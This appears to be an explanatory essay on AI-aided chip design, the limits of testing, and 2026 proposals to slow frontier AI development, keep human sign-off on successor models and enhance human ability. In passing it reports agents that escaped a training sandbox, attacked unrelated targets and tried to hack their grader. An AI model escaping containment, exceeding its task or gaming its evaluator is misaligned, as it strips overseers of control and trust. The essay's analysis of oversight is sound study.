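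### OpenAI's changes to AMD's chips

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, on its models' contribution to its own first AI chip, Jalapeño, and to processors made by AMD. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, gives the main figures:

| Design | Reported improvement | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño's vector unit | About 13% less area for logic cells | Engineers confirmed the changes on finished chips |
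| Jalapeño's matrix unit | About 10% less area for logic cells | Engineers confirmed the changes on finished chips |
| Key blocks of AMD's flagship graphics chip (GPU) | Up to 14% better power, performance and area | AMD included some changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture |
| Key blocks of AMD's next flagship processor (CPU) | A single-digit percentage gain in power, performance and area | AMD verified the changes |

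The models rewrote the code that describes the AMD circuits, in a language related to Verilog. OpenAI estimated that the GPU gains, achieved in under five months, equalled about a year's normal progress. The 14 per cent in the headline of Ferreira's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (2026) was the best result for an individual block, not for the whole chip. If that block took up a tenth of the chip and the entire gain were in area, the chip would shrink by 1.4 per cent.

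OpenAI sells the models, so it has an incentive to present the results favorably. AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is stronger evidence, because AMD will bear much of the cost if they are faulty. Flaws in a chip are harder to correct than flaws in software, since the company may have to make the chip again. Still, the decision shows only that AMD's engineers were satisfied with the design before manufacture, not that the finished GPU works.

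One of the Jalapeño changes shows how much engineers have to check. A new multiplier used about 15 per cent less area and took one clock cycle instead of two. Engineers have to establish that it gives the right answers, that signals can get through the circuit within one cycle, and that the surrounding parts are designed to receive the result a cycle earlier, since even a correct multiplier could otherwise break the unit around it.

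### What each kind of check misses

People can accept a design because they understand it, because it works in simulation, because software has proved it equivalent to a known design, or because they have tested the physical object. Each leaves different errors behind:

| Reason for accepting the design | What it can establish | Errors that can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody understands it | Why it works, and so how it should behave in untested conditions | Slips in the details, and effects missing from the explanation |
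| It works in simulation | How it behaves on the inputs tried, before anyone builds it | Inputs nobody tried, and physics the simulator leaves out |
| It is provably equivalent to a known design | The same outputs as the known design for every input | Faults in the known design, and problems with timing, heat or manufacture |
| The physical object passes its tests | How that object behaves in those conditions, including physics nobody modelled | Rare inputs, other conditions, other copies and later wear |

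Combining checks helps most when they have different weaknesses. Simulation and equivalence checking may both treat a circuit as ideal logic gates, and would then both miss an influence like that of Thompson's disconnected cells. A physical test would include that influence but can cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs to a large circuit, while a proof can cover them all.

The available checks depend on the design. Equivalence checking suits AlphaEvolve's rewrite because Google already had a correct circuit. A Princeton shape may have no earlier design to compare it with, so those researchers have to rely on simulation and measurement.

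*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) combines a readable design with physical testing. AI agents designed a processor, and the researchers ran it on an FPGA, the same general type of chip that Thompson used. It ran 18 of the 19 programs in a standard test collection, and the other did not fit in its memory. These tests do not rule out errors on rare combinations of instructions. Unlike Thompson's circuit, the processor follows the ordinary rules of digital design, which require signals to settle before each clock tick, and the researchers confirmed that it met those timing limits. A design that meets them with some margin is much less likely to depend on the quirks of one chip.

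The experiments with planted faults in code showed that understanding is the least reliable of the four for catching small errors. But it lets people predict how a design will behave in untested conditions and repair it when it fails. A ZME Science article raises the concern that errors will be harder to trace in chips nobody can explain, and that human designers may lose the knowledge they need to step in.

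### When people can do without understanding

People can safely use a design they don't understand if they can state exactly what it must do, check that easily and completely, and contain the damage if the check is wrong. AlphaEvolve's arithmetic circuit meets the first two conditions very well, which matters because a fault in a finished chip is hard to correct. A strange-looking amplifier on a laboratory bench meets all three, at least for the frequencies and temperatures the researchers measure. The same amplifier in a car's collision radar would need much more testing, since a failure there could kill someone.

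Thompson's circuit meets the first condition but not the second, because its behaviour depended on temperature and its position on the chip. More tests could have solved that problem, or at least shown where the circuit was safe to use. The scheduling rule does not fully meet the first condition, because nobody can write down in advance everything a good schedule requires. It therefore makes sense that Google wanted code its engineers could read.

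Trained AI models do badly on all three. Training resembles Thompson's search in that a program adjusts billions of numbers to improve a score, and no engineer decides what each number is for. The result can depend on accidental features of the training conditions that nobody notices until those conditions change. A laboratory can prove that its new chip multiplies correctly, but that proof does not show how the model running on it will behave.

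Nobody can write a full specification for such a model, as the example of honesty showed. Equivalence checking doesn't help either, because a new model is meant to do things the old one could not. The remaining option is testing, but twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁸⁰ sequences. Most would be gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to try. Failures also aren't reliably contained when the model works as an agent with access to other people's systems.

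Thompson's remedy was to test his circuits under more varied conditions, and laboratories can do the same with their AI models. But he could list the conditions that mattered: the chip, the temperature and the voltage. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI model, so a laboratory that cannot explain how its model works cannot tell how much its tests have missed.

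## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development so that people can keep up

In 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed limits on the pace of AI development to give people more time to test models thoroughly and work out what the tests have missed. They were responding to a worry that, at the present pace, human involvement only postpones the loss of control.

### The argument that human involvement is only a delay

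The argument has three premises. AI systems produce work faster than people can expand their capacity to review it. Companies that wait for their reviewers lose ground to competitors. And people cannot judge work that is far beyond their own ability. If all three are true, people may keep approving AI systems' work for years, but their approval will matter less and less.

In the September essay on the laboratories' plans, Piper imagines being in charge of AI research once AI does most of it. You receive an AI-written report on the next generation of models, and another arrives before you have finished reading it. Each new model you authorise for internal use makes the reports come faster. Hundreds of thousands of agents are pursuing research that even leading experts don't follow. The latest summary may describe two years' work done in two weeks, but an AI system wrote it, and you are not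 sure you can trust it. You are still in the loop, since you authorise each model, but you have to decide using information you cannot check.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI did most of the work, the government could get its revenue from AI companies instead, and citizens would have less leverage even though they still voted. Organisations that insisted on human decisions would lose ground to those that did not. People could lose control in this way without a rebellion by AI systems or a sudden jump in their abilities, and perhaps without anyone ever deciding to hand over control.

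Slowing the laboratories would help more with Piper's problem than with this one, because businesses could keep replacing people with existing models while new ones were delayed. A slower pace would at least give governments more time to change taxes and laws before citizens lost their leverage, though this would help only if governments acted in that time.

### How quickly the reviewable share shrinks

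A simple model shows what slowing down can achieve. Suppose people can review everything today, AI output doubles every *a* months and review capacity doubles every *b* months. After *t* months, the share that people can review is:

2^(*t*/*b* − *t*/*a*)

If output doubles every 6 months and review capacity every 24, then after two years there is 16 times as much work and twice as much capacity. The share of the work that people can review falls to an eighth of what it was, halving every 8 months. In the table, review capacity always doubles every 24 months and only the growth of output varies.

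| Output doubles every | Reviewable share halves every | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 12 months | 24 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 24 months | Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If output grows half as fast, the share of it that people can review takes three times as long to fall to any given level. The share stops falling only if review capacity grows at least as fast as output.

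Slowing down also makes every improvement in review last longer. A tool that doubled what each reviewer could check would make up for 8 months of decline at the faster pace and 24 months at the slower one.

A temporary pause does less. If output stops growing for six months while review capacity continues to grow, the share of output that people can review will reach any given low point eight months later than it would have without the pause. The two extra months come from the capacity added during the pause. Afterwards, the share falls as fast as before. If a company collects ideas during the pause and then uses them all at once, output may jump back to its old path, eliminating the delay.

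### How well the premises hold

Output is growing fast. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about a billion commits in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on pace for roughly 14 billion in a year. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that the number of agent-workdays per researcher at OpenAI rose elevenfold in five months. Useful output has probably grown less than that, but human reviewers could keep up only if it had grown far less.

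Public institutions are slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The European Union postponed its human oversight duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. If output doubles every 6 months, it grows more than sixfold in that time.

But the model counts every piece of output equally, though most of it matters little. People don't need to read a proof that a checker has verified, or every harmless command an agent runs. Important decisions, such as what to reward a new AI model for during training, are much rarer, and a company may make only a few of them a week even as its code grows tenfold. People who can no longer read everything could still make those decisions well if they knew which ones mattered and had a trustworthy account of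 each. The growth of output is therefore a serious threat to line-by-line review, but it is less certain that it threatens human control.

The evidence on whether slowing down hurts a company's competitive position is mixed. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". Michael Parekh reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) that Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 per cent in early trading when it announced its own plans to slow down in November. A rise in early trading is weak evidence, and Anthropic was probably better placed to wait than most companies. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the race. A company in third place might lose much more from the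 same delay.

Caution can also help a company recruit. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but it is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce.

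The most fundamental premise is the one about ability. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. People can supervise experts who know far more than they do. A patient who can't judge a surgeon's technique can still ask another surgeon, look up survival rates or sue. But these checks all rely on other people who understand surgery, and there may be nobody who understands the work of an AI system that surpasses everyone.

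A reviewer who doesn't understand a model could still refuse to approve it. Refusing takes power and will, but the reviewer only needs to recognize that nobody understands the model well enough. However, a reviewer who understood nothing would have to refuse every model or approve every model, and a company under pressure would not tolerate constant refusals for long.

For now, people have more than a nominal role in the largest decisions. OpenAI says that people there still make them, and its September pause suggests that at least some of those decisions take effect.

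### Anthropic's proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI. It said it expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. They would need to agree beforehand on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic did not propose answers to those questions, but it promised research on the systems a pause would need.

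In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons why he had changed his mind by September and wanted a slowdown to begin. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm of agents, with values no better than theirs, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

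He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which he compared to the way supervisors work inside some banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would help where competition law made this difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access, whatever other companies did.

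Amodei followed this on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. But he wants a law to include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The law would also set capability thresholds and block the training or release of models that crossed them without matching gains in safety.

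In the meantime, Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. Parekh lists the other measures, which Amodei describes as experiments. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January and paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

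The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it. Six 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, enough time to pass a law or finish a substantial piece of research. These figures hold only if progress stops during each wait. In practice, researchers could carry on with the previous model, so the real delay would be shorter.

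### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

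Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes (2026), in a comment on the post, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That seems too harsh, because OpenAI did suggest using perplexity as the measure and passing the first limit only if people can still monitor what the models do.

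Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge quantities of writing. The model sees the start of a passage and gives a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. If it gave the correct fragment a probability of *p*, its loss is −ln *p*. Researchers average this loss over many fragments, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely fragments.

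OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, which it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small drop in loss can therefore accompany a very large gain in ability, so it would matter a great deal exactly where a limit was set.

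If a company made a far better model without using more chips, perplexity would probably reveal it, but a limit on computing power would miss it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who points out that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it alone as a limit. Each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. A company with repetitive code would get a lower loss than a rival with an equally good model.

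His more serious objection is that perplexity does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, developers reward a model for outputs that score well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3, with roughly the same loss, scores 149. A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to agree is that a model rewarded for high scores can learn to pursue them by any means, much as the Hugging Face agents targeted their grader.

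Such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress if the leading companies' private models behave like the downloadable reasoning models studied in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, though Ivanov considers that far from certain. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). In the model of reviewable work, halving the growth rate of output lengthens the halving time from 8 months to 24, which would slow the decline greatly but not stop it.

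A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give every Z a probability of zero, making its perplexity infinite, so it would appear very weak by this measure. Auditors would spot this trick easily but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think such a party could fairly easily build a shared test for all companies, which would deal with Kaplan's complaint about comparability. They also think people could improve a flawed standard once it existed.

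Their main worry is overhang, meaning advances that companies discover during a slowdown but do not yet use. If the limit ended or a company broke it, these advances could produce very rapid gains, and a thief could use them at any time. They would therefore also limit research on better pretraining methods. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a broader plan. Companies would publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power, and would use no more than 15 per cent of it to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this plan, if it began in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration by a year. They do not think a year is enough, and would use it to set up stronger and more lasting rules.

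### A human decision before every successor

Ginns and colleagues do not expect an agreement to halt development soon, so they ask where people should be involved if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Their plan, developed for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, lets routine research run at full speed and reserves three kinds of decision for people.

Before each project, human researchers sort the AI's expected actions by risk. Any action that is hard to reverse, such as changing how the next model learns or the tests it must pass, needs a written case and a person's approval. If a safety system freezes a run, only a person on an outside review panel can release it, so no manager inside the company can override the freeze to save time. A person must also approve the creation or promotion of any successor model.

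Reviewing models between generations is a better use of people's time than approving each command. A company that trains four new models a year could have 20 people spend a month on each one.

By Amdahl's law, human sign-off can also limit the speed of development. If each review had to last at least 60 days, there could be no more than six generations a year, however fast the agents worked. This bottleneck would be deliberate, though companies usually try to remove such delays. It would not limit how much each generation could improve on the last, and a company might respond by making fewer, larger improvements, which would be harder to judge.

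Reviewers deciding whether to approve a successor would also rely on test results and reports that AI systems had largely produced, as in Piper's story. Requiring their sign-off gives them power and can give them time, but they would need other means to understand what they were approving.

The proposals differ in what would start a delay and what would end it:

| Proposal | What starts the delay | What ends it | Who decides |
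|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's option to pause (June) | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |
| Amodei's legal wait (November) | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days, unless extended | A government agency |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait (November) | A model that advances the frontier | 14 days | Anthropic |
| Altman and Brockman's limits (November) | A capability threshold, perhaps in perplexity | Evidence of adequate safeguards | Not specified |
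| Ginns and colleagues' sign-off (December) | Each successor model | Human approval | A person |

### Objections to slowing down

Many people object that a company that slows down alone will lose to its competitors. Anthropic says a pause by one laboratory would change who is in front without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Häggström replies that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Whether he is right depends partly on how rivals and governments would respond. A pause that rivals ignored would gain little time and remove a relatively careful company from the lead, but one that alarmed governments into acting could gain a great deal.

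Parekh reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Anthropic's six-week postponement would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. A year-long slowdown of the kind Larsen and Dean propose would use up all of it unless Chinese companies slowed down too. Short delays are therefore possible without an international agreement, but delays long enough for people to catch up would probably require one.

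Verifying such an agreement would be difficult. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many ordinary uses, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The trust needed for arms control treaties took decades to build. Evaluators working inside the companies could do much to solve this problem domestically, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But evaluators with access may not be able to publish everything they find, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. No country has offered foreign inspectors comparable access to its laboratories.

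Even inspectors with full access would need to know what counts as slowing down. A company might call an experiment safety research when its main effect is to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think it is much better to wrongly count a harmless activity as capabilities work than to let a company disguise capabilities work as something else. The simplest rule would count everything a company does as capabilities work, but that would give the company no reason to shift computing power towards safety.

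Sign-off could become a formality, as permission prompts can. A panel that has approved many models in a row will find it hard to refuse the next one, especially when thousands of jobs and billions of dollars depend on approval. Letting outsiders decide helps because they do not share the company's interests. Engineers could also test the panel with planted flaws, as companies can test code reviewers.

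A delay would also harm people who need cures that AI could speed up. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Delaying better models by a year might not delay every cure by a year, since clinical trials would still take time and existing models can already speed up research. But even if the delay led to five million deaths, it would be justified, judged by lives alone, if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by more than about one in 1,600. People will find that trade easy to accept or monstrous depending on whether they think the danger is real. Either way, they should agree that a delay that did nothing to reduce the danger would be indefensible.

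Some sceptics doubt that there is a runaway process to slow. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl describes a "hype train", and Giansiracusa, another critic, says that AI writing more code shows only that the technology is useful. That was a reasonable reading in June, but METR's later estimate that AI had helped to double Anthropic's rate of progress is harder to dismiss, although a doubling is far from a runaway process. If the sceptics are right, a wait such as Amodei's does little harm, because a company that cannot use a new model for research loses only the help the model would have given. A cap on computing power is riskier, because the company loses the computing power whether or not the sceptics are right.

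Karpf objects to who is making the proposals. He agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the companies in it should write the rules, particularly when the most prominent author heads the leading company. A rule that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. This conflict of interest is a good reason for lawmakers to set the terms, and Amodei's November plan does give much of the power to a government agency. It is a weaker reason to reject a slowdown, since the public could benefit from one even if Anthropic did too.

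### Telling a useful delay from an empty one

Amodei thought the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks today's models offer plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anyone proposing a delay should still be able to say, before it begins, what will be different when it ends.

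For example, a company might find that its reviewers notice 40 per cent of the faults planted in an AI system's research and decide not to train a successor until they notice 80 per cent. That delay has a goal, and everyone can see whether the company has reached it. If the company instead waits 90 days and the reviewers still notice 40 per cent, it faces the same decision, only later. A deadline is easier to enforce than a goal, so a law could reasonably set a minimum wait as well, but the end of the wait should not count as permission to continue.

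The time also has to go into lasting improvements, such as training reviewers, building better tests, passing laws or, as some people propose, improving human abilities. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 staff to safety and security is a better sign than the length of its wait, provided they stay there. If its other researchers spend the same weeks perfecting methods for the next model, part of the gain will disappear as soon as training resumes.

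Fourteen days is too short for most of this, but it is long enough for outside evaluators to examine a model before it starts to shape its successor. That review would be worth having if the evaluators could stop the company from going ahead, but under the voluntary arrangement Anthropic decides whether to proceed.

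## Proposals to use AI to enhance people

People could use the time a delay provides to become more capable. Under this proposal, laboratories and governments would first use AI to develop technologies that improve human thinking, so that people could keep understanding and steering AI as it advanced. The limits on AI that Altman and Brockman proposed in November would allow for this, because they would loosen as people's abilities grew. Some supporters want enhancement during a slowdown, while others see it as the alternative to one.

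Enhancement goes further than giving people better software. A reviewer who uses an AI critic reads its comments on a screen and decides what to do with them. Biological enhancement, such as through gene therapy, would improve the reviewer's own brain, which would stay improved even if the critic stopped working. A brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it, could link the reviewer to an AI system so closely that the AI becomes part of how the reviewer thinks. The reviewer would lose most of the extra ability if the connection were cut.

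### The older idea of computers as tools

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider set out an early version of the tool view in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). After tracking his own working time, he estimated that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparation such as finding information, plotting graphs and calculating. He wanted computers to take over this routine work while people set goals, formed hypotheses and judged results. He wrote of coupling brains and computers tightly, but he had screens, keyboards and speech in mind. He also expected machines to outdo people at most kinds of thinking eventually, so the partnership would be temporary, lasting perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500.

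Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that people's abilities depend on their language, tools, methods and training as well as their brains. To illustrate this, he had people write with a pencil tied to a brick, which slowed them down badly. He thought a society that had only such pencils would write less and might come to think differently. By the same reasoning, a better tool can improve people's thinking without changing their brains.

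The AI critic models and specification tests that help today's reviewers belong to this tradition. Supporters of enhancement doubt that such tools will be enough, because people would still rely on their eyes and hands to keep up with systems that may one day think thousands of times faster.

### Four versions of the proposal

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain network, argued in 2023 that people who gave orders to a far more intelligent machine would not stay in charge for long. He compared the machine to an adult who is legally an eight-year-old's slave but could probably talk the child into signing a release. His sequel, *d/acc* (2025), restates his plan in three stages. Developers should now build AI tools rather than highly autonomous agents. Virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals and brain-computer interfaces would then tighten the feedback between people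 and AI. In the end, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would be "a tightly coupled combination of machines and us". Buterin expects human involvement at every step to reduce the temptation to leave high-level planning to the AI.

Sam Altman was more concerned with rivalry. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, he predicted conflict between any two species that both want to dominate the planet, and called a merger with AI "probably our best-case scenario". He wrote that it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. His recent language is milder and closer to Engelbart's view. The Nation (2026) quotes a post from May in which he said OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people".

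Elon Musk, a founder of the brain implant company Neuralink, thinks the speed of communication between people and AI is crucial. In Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), he said that an AI system would act independently if people communicated too slowly, and that the more separate it was from people, the more likely it would be to turn on them. He therefore wants to add a layer of AI to the brain that "feels like it's part of you", and imagines billions of people with such a layer making decisions about the future together.

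Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to make people more intelligent without merging them with AI. He and his colleague Nate Soares argue that whoever builds superhuman AI will lose control of it by default (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI worldwide while researchers look for ways to produce people able to make it safe. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he wrote that he might exempt AI trained solely for biology and biotechnology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated the halt. His proposal therefore gives AI a much smaller role in enhancement than the others do.

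| | What changes in people | Purpose | What happens to AI meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | Ever closer coupling with AI | To take part in each step of a decision | It continues, perhaps with a temporary cut in computing power |
| Altman in 2017 | A merger in some form | To avoid a conflict between people and AI | It continues, because probably nobody can stop it |
| Musk | An AI layer linked to the brain | To tie AI to human wishes | It continues |
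| Yudkowsky | Greater biological intelligence | To solve the safety problem before anyone builds superintelligence | It stops worldwide |

The main disagreement is about whether AI development has to stop in the meantime. Buterin found one criticism of his 2023 essay especially compelling, which was that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon for the technologies he favours. He now supports making people legally liable for harm their AI does. If he became convinced that stronger measures were necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and predicts that the world will go ahead without them. It says people will need an "accelerated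 fusion of man and machine" to keep their grasp on events. Musk went further in July. "Even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it," he said in an interview with The Economist, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

If nobody can or should stop AI development, human enhancement has to keep up with systems that improve every few months. Yudkowsky's proposal to halt AI requires much less of enhancement, but it works only if governments can agree on a halt and enforce it.

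### Whether people fail for lack of ability

The case for enhancement depends on four claims: oversight fails because people lack the capacity for it, enhancement can supply that capacity, it can do so in time, and the enhanced person will be the one in control.

Much of the evidence from today's systems suggests that oversight is failing for reasons other than reviewers' lack of intelligence. In the planted-fault experiments, reviewers found many more security holes when asked to focus on security. Anthropic's testers approved plainly dangerous commands, and a more intelligent tester might just have got bored sooner. Intelligence also doesn't help a reviewer whose objections cannot stop a merge or whose bonus depends on approving it. Companies could fix many of these problems now by hiring more reviewers, showing them fewer prompts and giving them a real veto.

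Supporters can reply that people understand the work in these examples when they pay attention. Another week or a stronger veto would do little for a reviewer who cannot understand the work at all, except let them refuse everything. Even the best researchers cannot yet explain how a trained AI model works, so they may already be in this position when judging whether its successor will be safe. Lack of ability therefore doesn't explain careless code review well, but it could plausibly explain poor oversight of the hardest decisions at AI laboratories, and this explanation will become more plausible as models improve.

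### Whether enhancement can supply enough of it

Faster communication with a computer may add very little understanding. Suppose a reviewer at the online shop needs 20 minutes to understand a change to the refund code and 10 seconds to type a verdict. An implant that sent the verdict instantly would save less than 1 per cent of the time. It might deliver the code to the brain faster, but the reviewer would still have to work out whether the refund was right. Tim Urban, who wrote the Wait But Why article, pointed out to Musk that people would still think far more slowly than computers. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct".

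Even a large improvement in human reviewers' abilities would offset exponential growth in AI output only briefly. If the share of AI output that people can review halves every 8 months, making every reviewer ten times more capable would offset only about 27 months of that decline. To help permanently, enhancement would have to keep improving about as fast as AI output grows, which is hard to imagine if each improvement needs another operation.

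People may not have to match the AI, because narrowing the gap would already help. By the rating formula that Engels and colleagues used, an overseer who halves an 800-point gap wins about nine times as often, but still loses more than 90 per cent of the games. Yudkowsky's proposal handles this problem better, because his enhanced researchers would have to solve the safety problem only once, before a superintelligence existed, rather than supervise one as it worked. A small number of exceptional people might manage that. But nobody knows how intelligent they would need to be, or whether they could solve the problem without experimenting on the systems he wants to ban.

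### Which steps AI can speed up

An enhancement must go through many steps before it helps anyone oversee AI, and AI can shorten some of these steps far more than others.

| Step | How much AI could shorten it |
|---|---|
| Designing a device or a gene therapy | A lot, since AI can propose and simulate many designs |
| Decoding brain signals | A lot, since this is mostly finding patterns in data |
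| Analysing trial results | A lot, once the results exist |
| Surgery and recovery | A little, through better planning and robots |
| Long-term safety trials | Very little, because harm that takes five years to appear takes five years to observe |
| Approval | Somewhat, since AI can prepare and check documents, but regulators still need the trial results |
| Uptake and training | A little, because healthy people have to agree to the procedure and then learn to use it |

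By Amdahl's law, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster a whole programme can go. For example, a 15-year programme might spend 5 years on design, decoding and analysis and 10 on everything else. If AI made design, decoding and analysis 50 times faster, they would take about five weeks, but the programme would still take just over 10 years.

Musk's own forecasts suggest that AI may surpass human intelligence before healthy people can get brain implants. Ma (2024) reports in Fortune that Musk would consider augmenting people without neurological problems only after thousands of patients had used Neuralink's implants for years and the risks had proved low. Even if thousands of patients received implants in 2027 and five years of use were enough, healthy people could not start until 2032. But Musk said in July 2026 that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about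 five years, or around 2031. These dates would lead to the outcome he warned against in 2017, developing superintelligence too far before a merged interface was ready.

Supporters have several ways to shorten the wait. Devices worn on the wrist or in front of the eyes need no surgery, so they could arrive much sooner, though they would improve how people use computers more than how they think. A few hundred volunteers could also accept risks that regulators would never allow for the public, as test pilots do. Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. This may be true of funding and design, where low priority causes most of the delay, but side effects that develop slowly would still take just as long to appear.

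Enhancement therefore seems unlikely to arrive in time unless AI development slows by years. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days per model would add little time for a ten-year programme, and the one or two years Buterin has in mind would cover a fifth of it at most. Anyone who expects superintelligence in 20 years can be much more hopeful.

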